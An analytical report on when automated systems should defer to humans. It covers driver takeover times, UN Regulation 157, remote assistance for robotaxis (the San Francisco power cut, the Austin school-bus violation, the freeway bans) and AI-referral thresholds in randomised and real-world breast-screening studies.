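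Braking takes time to reverse the trend, even when the driver does everything right. With *s* as the gap, *c* as the closing speed and *b* as the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead,

rate of change of time to collision = −1 + *s* × *b* / *c*²

so the time to collision starts to rise only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. If the gap is 40 metres and closes at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds and *b* has to exceed 2.5 m/s². After one more second without braking, the gap is 30 metres, the time to collision is 3 seconds and *b* has to exceed 3.3 m/s².

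Drivers tend to intervene when a situation is already getting worse, and nobody knows what the system would have done in the next five seconds, so the 78.5% does not mean that taking over made these situations more dangerous. The drivers may also be unusual, since many contributed recordings made with openpilot, a driver-assistance program. But they were supposed to be watching the road, and a driver who had been reading a newspaper would be less prepared to take over.

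### How early the warning has to come

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 150 metres in 5 seconds and 300 metres in 10. Liang and colleagues divide the time a driver needs into the takeover time and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. In the experiments they compare, the suggested time allowances left an average buffer of 6 seconds. In one experiment that tested several buffers, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

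A monitor needs time too, because it has to measure a shift before it can ask for help. The distance before the hazard at which the shift must become measurable is

warning distance = speed × (monitor delay + takeover time + buffer)

The table assumes a monitor delay of 1 second and a buffer of 4.

| Takeover time | Total time | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average of the pooled experiments) | 7.7 s | 103 m | 231 m |
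| 10 s (an invented slow driver) | 15 s | 201 m | 450 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest driver in the unhurried simulator experiment) | 30.7 s | 411 m | 921 m |

One second is an optimistic estimate for a monitor that compares groups of images, as SafeML does. If it compares the last 200 images and the camera records 30 a second, the group takes 6.7 seconds to fill with foggy images. At 30 m/s, the car drives 200 metres into the fog in that time, and the warning distance for an average driver grows to about 400 metres.

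De Winter and colleagues doubt that cars can detect hazards far enough ahead. Experimenters most often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, which at 120 km/h means the car must detect the hazard from 233 metres away. They argue that a car that can reliably recognise an obstacle at that range should be able to brake or steer around it without help.

At 30 mph on a dry road, software with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop at a stop sign. A driver who brakes 2.72 seconds after a request travels about 36 metres before braking and about 12 more while stopping, so the request has to come about 49 metres before the line. If fog hides the sign until the car is 40 metres away, the software can still stop the car, but an average driver who gets a request at that moment cannot. On a wet road, the software needs about 51 metres and the driver about 74, so neither can stop in time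 from 40 metres.

A handover therefore helps little with a single missed sign. It can help in a condition such as fog, if the car recognises the condition before it reaches any particular hazard. The car should also slow down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s², it slows from 30 to 15 m/s in 7.5 seconds, over 169 metres. It then travels half as far in each further second of the driver's delay as it would have at 30 m/s.

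Some events leave a driver no time to take over. The car has to respond itself if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van two seconds ahead, a sensor fails in the middle of a bend, or another vehicle cuts in. Cut-ins occurred in 82 of the 749 safety-critical takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed.

Other failures produce no request because the system doesn't detect them. In 97 of the same 749 cases, a vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. De Winter and colleagues point out that in crashes with Tesla's Autopilot, the system neither detected the hazard nor asked the driver to take over. They also cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements in test cars in the United States, in which the human started three-quarters of them. In the pooled experiments, by contrast, 93% of the takeover times followed a request, so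 most research on takeovers is based on the assumption that the monitor has already worked.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rule on handing control to a driver is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. Such a system drives within its lane while the driver does something else. According to the regulation's introduction, reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, the system must manage all situations while it is on, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. When the system asks the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand, it must switch off any screen the driver is using for other activities. This should help the driver look back at the road.

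If the driver does not respond to the demand to take over, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally ends in a stop. Eriksson, in slides for the European research project L3Pilot, quotes a provision that the manoeuvre starts no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand begins. During the manoeuvre, the system must minimise the risk to the car's occupants and other road users.

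Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time but much shorter than the slowest. A driver who needed 25.7 seconds, as the slowest did in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, could find the car already coming to a stop. The provision also depends on the system driving safely for at least ten seconds after it decides to hand over. That is realistic if the car is approaching the end of a mapped road, but less so if fog has already impaired the cameras, because the car still relies on them until the driver responds. A monitor for this kind of handover has to detect the shift at least ten seconds, or 361 metres at 130 km/h, before perception becomes unsafe.

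That speed is the current maximum. The original regulation limited speed to 60 km/h, and amendments that the UN forum adopted in June 2022 raised the limit and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The United Nations treaty list shows further amendments every year up to 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes one that restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind.

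GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes several proposals from 2026. One would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new global rules for automated driving. In May, the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers report critical incidents to the approval authority. A UN working party has also supported a change for systems that drivers can switch on in more than one country. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries, neither the 2025 amendment nor these proposals would change the ten seconds.

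### Drivers who stop watching

With a level 2 system, the driver is supposed to notice trouble without being asked to take over. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, which analysed video of drivers using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on public roads, notes that such systems depend on a person monitoring for long periods. Carmakers add safeguards, such as reminders to look at the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested these safeguards and found them not robust enough (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*).

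Supervision failed most clearly in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes. Nation Thailand reported that the NTSB found the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was visually distracted throughout the trip.

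The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive. It could not predict her path because it kept changing her classification between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time. If it had alerted the driver at first detection, someone who took over in the average time would have had almost three seconds left to brake or steer. But it did not yet predict a collision, so it had no basis for an alert. A monitor that checked whether an object kept the same label from frame to frame might have provided one.

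Only a person who was already watching could have covered that gap, and the test relied on the operator to do so. The NTSB therefore wanted companies applying to test such cars to plan for inattentive operators. It also asked NHTSA to check that testers adequately monitor their operators' engagement.

Drivers can also stop paying attention to a system that asks for help too often. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts, who argue that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they don't respond. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Huang and Pitts compared allowances of 4 and 7 seconds, which cannot show how a driver responds after a month of needless requests. In the pooled experiments, drivers were a full second faster at their second takeover, which suggests the opposite, but they were practising over an hour or so with requests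 that usually required a response.

The best threshold depends heavily on how much false handovers reduce the driver's reliability. Suppose, with invented figures, that software would err on 5 of 1,000 approaches to a junction. A monitor flags 4 of these errors and 40 approaches that would have gone well, so 40 of the 44 requests are false handovers. If the driver still responds properly to 60% of requests, the handovers catch 2.4 errors on average. A more sensitive threshold flags all 5 errors but adds another 100 false handovers. If the driver now responds properly to only 40% of requests, the handovers catch just 2 errors. The threshold rule that includes human error treats the driver's error probability as fixed, but here it depends on the threshold.

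### What crash records can show

If supervised automation prevented many crashes, crash records should show it. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for this effect in police-reported crashes of BMW and Nissan vehicles in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, a partial automation system, had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on motorways and similar roads than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking. But the reduction was larger, at 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system.

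Something else about the cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. For example, Rogues with the system generally had better headlights, and their lane-departure crashes on motorways were 43% less frequent in the dark. The BMW system did not significantly reduce crashes compared with lane-departure prevention alone. IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, not a safety technology.

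That conclusion goes a little further than the data. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet notes that Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash, so miles driven with it off could have masked a benefit or harm from using it.

NHTSA's investigation of nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility is more relevant to when a car should alert its driver. It has the opposite weakness, because it looks at crashes without including how far the same cars drove safely in such conditions.

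Neither source isolates the effect of a deferral threshold. The cars in the IIHS comparison differ in steering assistance, headlights and type of buyer, with no known difference in the threshold for alerting the driver. NHTSA describes nine crashes but no comparable journeys on which the car alerted the driver earlier. Tesla updated its detector, but the only estimate of the effect is the company's own.

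A manufacturer could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning one of two thresholds to each of a set of otherwise identical cars and following every journey, including those without a takeover request. Comparing crashes would require a very large fleet because crashes are so rare. Comparing the shortest time to collision after each takeover would give an answer sooner, and Wang and Zhou's records show that ordinary cars can provide this data. But the analysts would also have to count dangerous moments when nobody took over. Otherwise, a threshold that produced many easy, needless handovers would look safer than it was.

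### Handover with ample warning

Most of these difficulties shrink when the car's exit from its operational design domain is predictable well in advance. A map can show a motorway exit or planned roadworks long before any sensor detects them. De Winter and colleagues see no reason for a short deadline in such cases and suggest 20 seconds or more, in which a car at 30 m/s travels at least 600 metres.

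With a full minute's warning, a car at 108 km/h would travel 1.8 kilometres before the handover deadline. In the slowest experiment in the pooled data, drivers received a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Most of them would have been driving with about half a minute left. The system would still be working normally during the countdown, so if a driver did not respond, it would have time to find a lay-by or a service area instead of stopping in the lane.

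Researchers disagree about how much warning is too much. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the warning grows longer than the time drivers take to respond, but get worse once it is unnecessarily long. One study they cite tested warnings of 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 acceptable, while another found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The reason for the request probably matters too, because an unexplained request on an empty road looks like a mistake, while a countdown to the exit on the navigation screen does not.

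Fog can sometimes allow a planned exit too. If a weather service or a car further along the road reports a fog bank two kilometres ahead, a car at 30 m/s will reach it in 67 seconds. That is enough time for nearly any driver to put down a newspaper and take the wheel, but it doesn't help the driver see through the fog. If neither the driver nor the software can see well enough, it is better to slow down or leave the road before the fog begins.

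## What does the record of driverless fleets show about remote help?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take the wheel, so when its software can't interpret a scene, it sends a question to a person in an office. Companies used to publish little about this. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistants to seven companies. His office has released the replies from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

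### Advice to the car, or control of it

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had over 3,000 cars in six US cities when it replied. According to its letter, Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, which the company's system passes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle. The answer usually arrives within seconds. The car's software stays in control throughout and decides whether to use the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

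Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before anyone answers. Many of these requests are probably false handovers, but they do little harm as long as the car doesn't have to wait for the reply.

Assistants only advise, with one exception. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo wrote that nobody had used this tool outside training.

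Tesla's assistants can do more. They can advise the car, change its path, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's letter, they can also drive it directly if everything else fails. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it on foot.

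The speed limit matters because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. Tesla gave no latency figures. Waymo's median one-way latency was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Such delays are less of a problem for advice than for remote steering, because the car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect at that moment.

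Five of the companies (Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) wrote that a vehicle that loses contact with its remote assistants can stop safely on its own. Remote help therefore supplements the minimal risk condition rather than replacing it.

### What the 70 assistants count

Waymo wrote that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company "employs" 70. These are different claims, because keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

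There were about 43 cars for each assistant on duty, but this ratio doesn't show how much help the cars need. If each request occupies an assistant for 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer at most 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour on average, so this staffing would allow up to about one answered request every 2.8 miles.

Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Waymo argued that the number would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and that a raw count isn't material because most requests resolve themselves. May Mobility objected that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro feared that disclosing details of its operations could create security vulnerabilities. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles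 fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

Markey's office argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are, or how risky, without knowing how often they receive remote help. Futurism quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, as saying that companies keep this number quiet because it would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

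The companies are right that a raw count would mix cabin checks with decisions about traffic. However, Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, and the companies withheld that figure too. It would exclude both cabin checks and questions the car resolved on its own.

### When all the cars ask at once

If each car in a fleet of 3,000, about the size of Waymo's, asks for help once an hour and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, the requests occupy 3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25 assistants on average. The request rate and the 30 seconds are invented for this example.

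| Requests per car per hour | Requests from the fleet per hour | Assistants needed | Initial growth of the backlog with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | none |
| 2.8 | 8,400 | 70 | none, but no slack |
| 6 | 18,000 | 150 | 9,600 requests an hour |

If the cars ask for help independently, the number of busy assistants in the first row varies around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5. A manager who saw such a week would consider 70 assistants more than enough. But a power cut, a storm or a street festival makes many cars uncertain at the same time for the same reason, just as fog makes two detectors miss the same sign.

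The backlog can't keep growing at 9,600 an hour, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. If every car stops while it waits, about 1,000 cars are stationary after ten minutes. The number levels off at about 1,600, when the 1,400 cars still driving send as many requests as the assistants can answer. Each car then waits about 11 minutes for 30 seconds of help.

A single city can cause the overload. If 800 cars are in the affected area and the other 2,200 ask for help once an hour as usual, the 70 assistants fall behind when each affected car asks more than about eight times an hour. A taxi that meets a dark traffic light every few minutes could reach that rate.

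### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that these requests spiked. This created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

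Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In its filing with the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, it counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the peak of the outage. The similarity to the 1,600 waiting cars in the example is a coincidence. Several accounts of the evening confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, which makes about two long stops per car. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the remaining cars.

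The stops were harmful mainly because of where they happened. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stationary Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

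Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That seems right for each individual car. Stopping to request help is reasonable at an unfamiliar dark junction, and at a quiet moment the answer would have come in seconds. The problem was that the rule for requesting help didn't depend on how many other cars were requesting it. As in the queueing model described earlier, a deferral does more harm when more requests are already waiting.

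Waymo has since changed the rule, describing the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment. It now sends its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, it raised the deferral threshold for power cuts. In the example above, cutting requests from six to two per car per hour would reduce the assistants needed from 150 to 50, so the 70 on duty would be enough.

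But the company hasn't published how often the assistants' answers differed from what the car would have done, so outsiders can't tell how useful the checks were. If the checks never changed the outcome, dropping them would do no harm. If a car's own plan is wrong at one dark signal in a hundred and an assistant would have caught every mistake, 7,000 crossings without a check would include about 70 mistakes.

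Waymo told city supervisors in March that it had also improved its staffing for large incidents, but it gave no numbers. Zoox told Markey that it can reduce the number of robotaxis in service when its assistants become too busy. This limits the queue of help requests without making the software handle more situations on its own.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote help came too late in the power cut, while in Austin, Texas, it came promptly but was wrong. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars had illegally passed such buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

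NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the next violation with a published account, which came a month later. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up children, flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

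Before the reply arrived, the car had done everything a designer could want from deferral. It had stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent exactly the right question. Waiting was safe, but the reply led the car to commit a violation. No improvement to the car's measure of its own uncertainty would have prevented this.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, but his office regards the Austin case as a reason to doubt them. The assurance is more believable when the car can check the advice itself. If a remote assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But if the car requests help to determine whether a bus has its signals on, its own evidence is already inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A company could require a second assistant to agree before the car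 takes the riskier action, though this would help less than it seems if both assistants look at the same unclear picture.

Markey's office also asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered old images. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, but the assistant was in Michigan, so the distance to the Philippines doesn't explain the mistake.

Calculating an error rate from this one wrong answer would require the number of school-bus questions that assistants answered correctly, which Waymo has not published. The NTSB is also investigating similar violations that occurred on 14 January and, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, on 25 March. The agency's public account of the January cases describes an assistant's role only in the first.

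### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. One passenger told reporters that his car had sped up past construction signs and lights while police pursued it. Waymo paused freeway rides in May.

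In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars. The stated cause was that the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). According to the recall report, the cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway service resumed later in the year.

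On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions for those in May. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that the company issued another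 recall on 20 November, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Waymo is fixing the problem with a software update. The DMV will lift its restriction only when the company has shown that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

There is no public information on whether any of these cars asked for help, and neither the DMV nor Waymo mentioned it in their statements on the November incidents. If the cars didn't ask, these were missed handovers. If they did, the assistants answered either wrongly, as in Austin, or too late. Missed handovers are more likely given the cause Waymo reported for the June recall, because software that doesn't recognise a closure has nothing to trigger a question about it. As with any closed lane, tests on perturbed images could not have revealed this problem.

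Asking for help is also harder on a freeway. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 metres while it waits five seconds for an answer. Stopping to wait, as it does in the city, is hazardous in a fast lane. Waymo wrote to Markey that remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

### Withdrawing from a whole type of road

California's order replaced case-by-case deferral with a much cruder rule: the cars can't drive on freeways at all, so they no longer have to recognise which freeway closures they can't handle. In the risk calculation, the order reduces freeway exposure to zero and leaves the error rate on freeways unchanged.

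The main advantage of this method is that it needs no runtime monitor. A car may measure the density of fog incorrectly or fail to detect a row of cones, but its map reliably shows whether a road is a freeway. The decision can also use the record of the whole fleet, whereas a car approaching its first closure has only its own sensors.

Withdrawal also removes every trip that would have gone well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 freeway trips include 20 on which the software fails to recognise a closure. If the cars request help on 5 of these and the assistants always answer correctly, 15 cars still enter a work zone. At one injury per 50 entries, that is an average of 0.3 injuries. Withdrawal prevents these, but the passengers now travel on city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. Withdrawal therefore reduces total injuries only if the detours cause fewer than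 0.3 additional injuries per 100,000 trips. Neither the DMV nor Waymo has published such a comparison, and the DMV's stated concern was for the construction workers, who gain nothing from the trips.

A company can also withdraw only part of its service. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. California bars driverless testing on freeways, but Waymo has continued to test on them with trained specialists behind the wheel. A fleet could also avoid only the freeways with announced roadworks, but this depends on accurate notices and wouldn't have helped with the traffic break.

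### What the crash statistics measure

Waymo's crash record looks very good, though the comparisons with human drivers are the company's own. In its February 2026 letter, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By November, according to Potter, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. An independent analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars.

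None of this evidence isolates the effect of remote help. The statistics compare human drivers with a combination of sensors, software, remote assistants, a choice of roads and a policy of stopping when in doubt. All of Waymo's driverless cars have assistants, so there is no group without them for comparison. If the service has 90% fewer serious crashes, the assistants might account for much of the reduction or none of it, and they might even have caused a few of the remaining crashes.

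The crash figures also leave out most of what remote help affects. They would not include the power cut or the school-bus violation, because an ambulance stuck behind a stationary taxi is not a crash, and neither is an illegal pass that hits nobody. A crash rate is also a poor measure of the assistants' work because they aren't there to prevent collisions in real time, and often help only afterwards. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, the car braked on its own, and an assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

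The figures also don't resolve the dispute over freeways, because the human benchmarks on Waymo's safety website are for surface streets, according to the company's filing with its state regulator.

The companies could measure the value of remote help without a new experiment. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car. For each request, analysts could compare what the car would have done without an answer, what the assistant replied, and what the recordings later showed to be correct. Suppose the car's best guess was wrong on 300 of 10,000 school-bus questions and the assistant was wrong on 50. Asking would have led to 250 fewer mistakes, which analysts would weigh against any harm caused by waiting. The logs would omit road closures that the cars never noticed, so analysts would have to find those in driving recordings or police reports.

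## What do trials outside driving show about whether deferral reduces harm?

A breast screening trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without software that divides up the work, so it has the comparison group that Waymo's crash record lacks.

In breast cancer screening, women have regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breasts. In the UK and much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany, if either radiologist finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Software can also score each mammogram for signs of cancer, and a threshold on that score can determine how much human attention it gets.

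### One reader or two

The randomised trial, MASAI, took place at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. It compared standard double reading with reading supported by Transpara, a program that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a later study of the same program, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas. In an example shown in Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*, the radiologists read the mammogram first without these marks and then with them.

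The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

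| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with the software, and screening found 29% more cancers per woman. The threshold explains the drop in readings but probably not the increase in cancers found, because no mammogram got more readers than it would in standard screening. Radiologists more likely found the extra cancers because of the marks on the images, or because they took more care with mammograms they knew the software had scored highly. The trial tested all of these features together, so it cannot separate their effects.

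Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because some would never have made the woman ill. A better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The news site ecancer reported in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that the software "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, but the data are also compatible with no reduction, or with an increase of up to 18%. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

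The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without. Sensitivity counts all detected cancers equally, including any harmless ones. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

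The trial's main lesson for deferral is that one radiologist, instead of two, can read mammograms with low scores without a large increase in missed cancers, at least when the software also helps that radiologist. The trial did not test having no radiologist read these mammograms.

### Two thresholds in German screening

Decision referral goes further in dividing the work. It uses two thresholds on the software's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The software classifies a mammogram as normal if the score is below the lower threshold and as suspicious if it is above the upper one. It leaves the cases in between unclassified for the radiologist to decide.

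*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of this method that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read these. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal after the software had rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning and showed the suspicious area. The researchers call this warning the safety net.

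Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000 respectively. These rates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

Radiologists often disagreed with the software. They saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. A consensus conference also reviewed 8,032 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

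Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the group that used the software, 20 cancers would have been missed. For each of them, about 94 healthy women would have avoided a recall and about 7,700 fewer mammograms would have been read. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the loss assigned to a missed cancer, just as the threshold rule for a car depends on assigned losses.

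PRAIM can't establish that the software caused the improvement, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use it and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms with the software and switched to another program for the rest, partly because the software's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This left a higher proportion of cancers in the comparison group.

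The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave more weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, given the radiologists involved and the tag. The recall rate was 16% higher with the software before weighting and 2.5% lower afterwards, so the finding about recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. Several checks supported the adjustment, including one with a dummy intervention that correctly showed almost no effect. But weighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for using or not using the software, such as a radiologist opening a mammogram in her usual program because it looked odd.

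PRAIM had also not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. It is therefore unclear how much harm the earlier diagnoses prevented.

### Simulations with recorded decisions

Before PRAIM, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated decision referral with old German mammograms. The software decided the clear cases, and the radiologists' recorded decisions were used for the rest. The table shows the results at two screening sites that had supplied none of the training data. Leibig and colleagues used separate validation data to set both thresholds, the first so that the stated share of cancers scored above it and the second so that the stated share of normal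 mammograms scored below it.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal mammograms cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, thresholds 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall, but the two together could outperform either one because the software was more accurate on the cases where it was confident. The results depend on the thresholds. The last pair of thresholds finds the most cancers, but it produces more false alarms than a radiologist alone and leaves more mammograms for people to read than the other pairs do.

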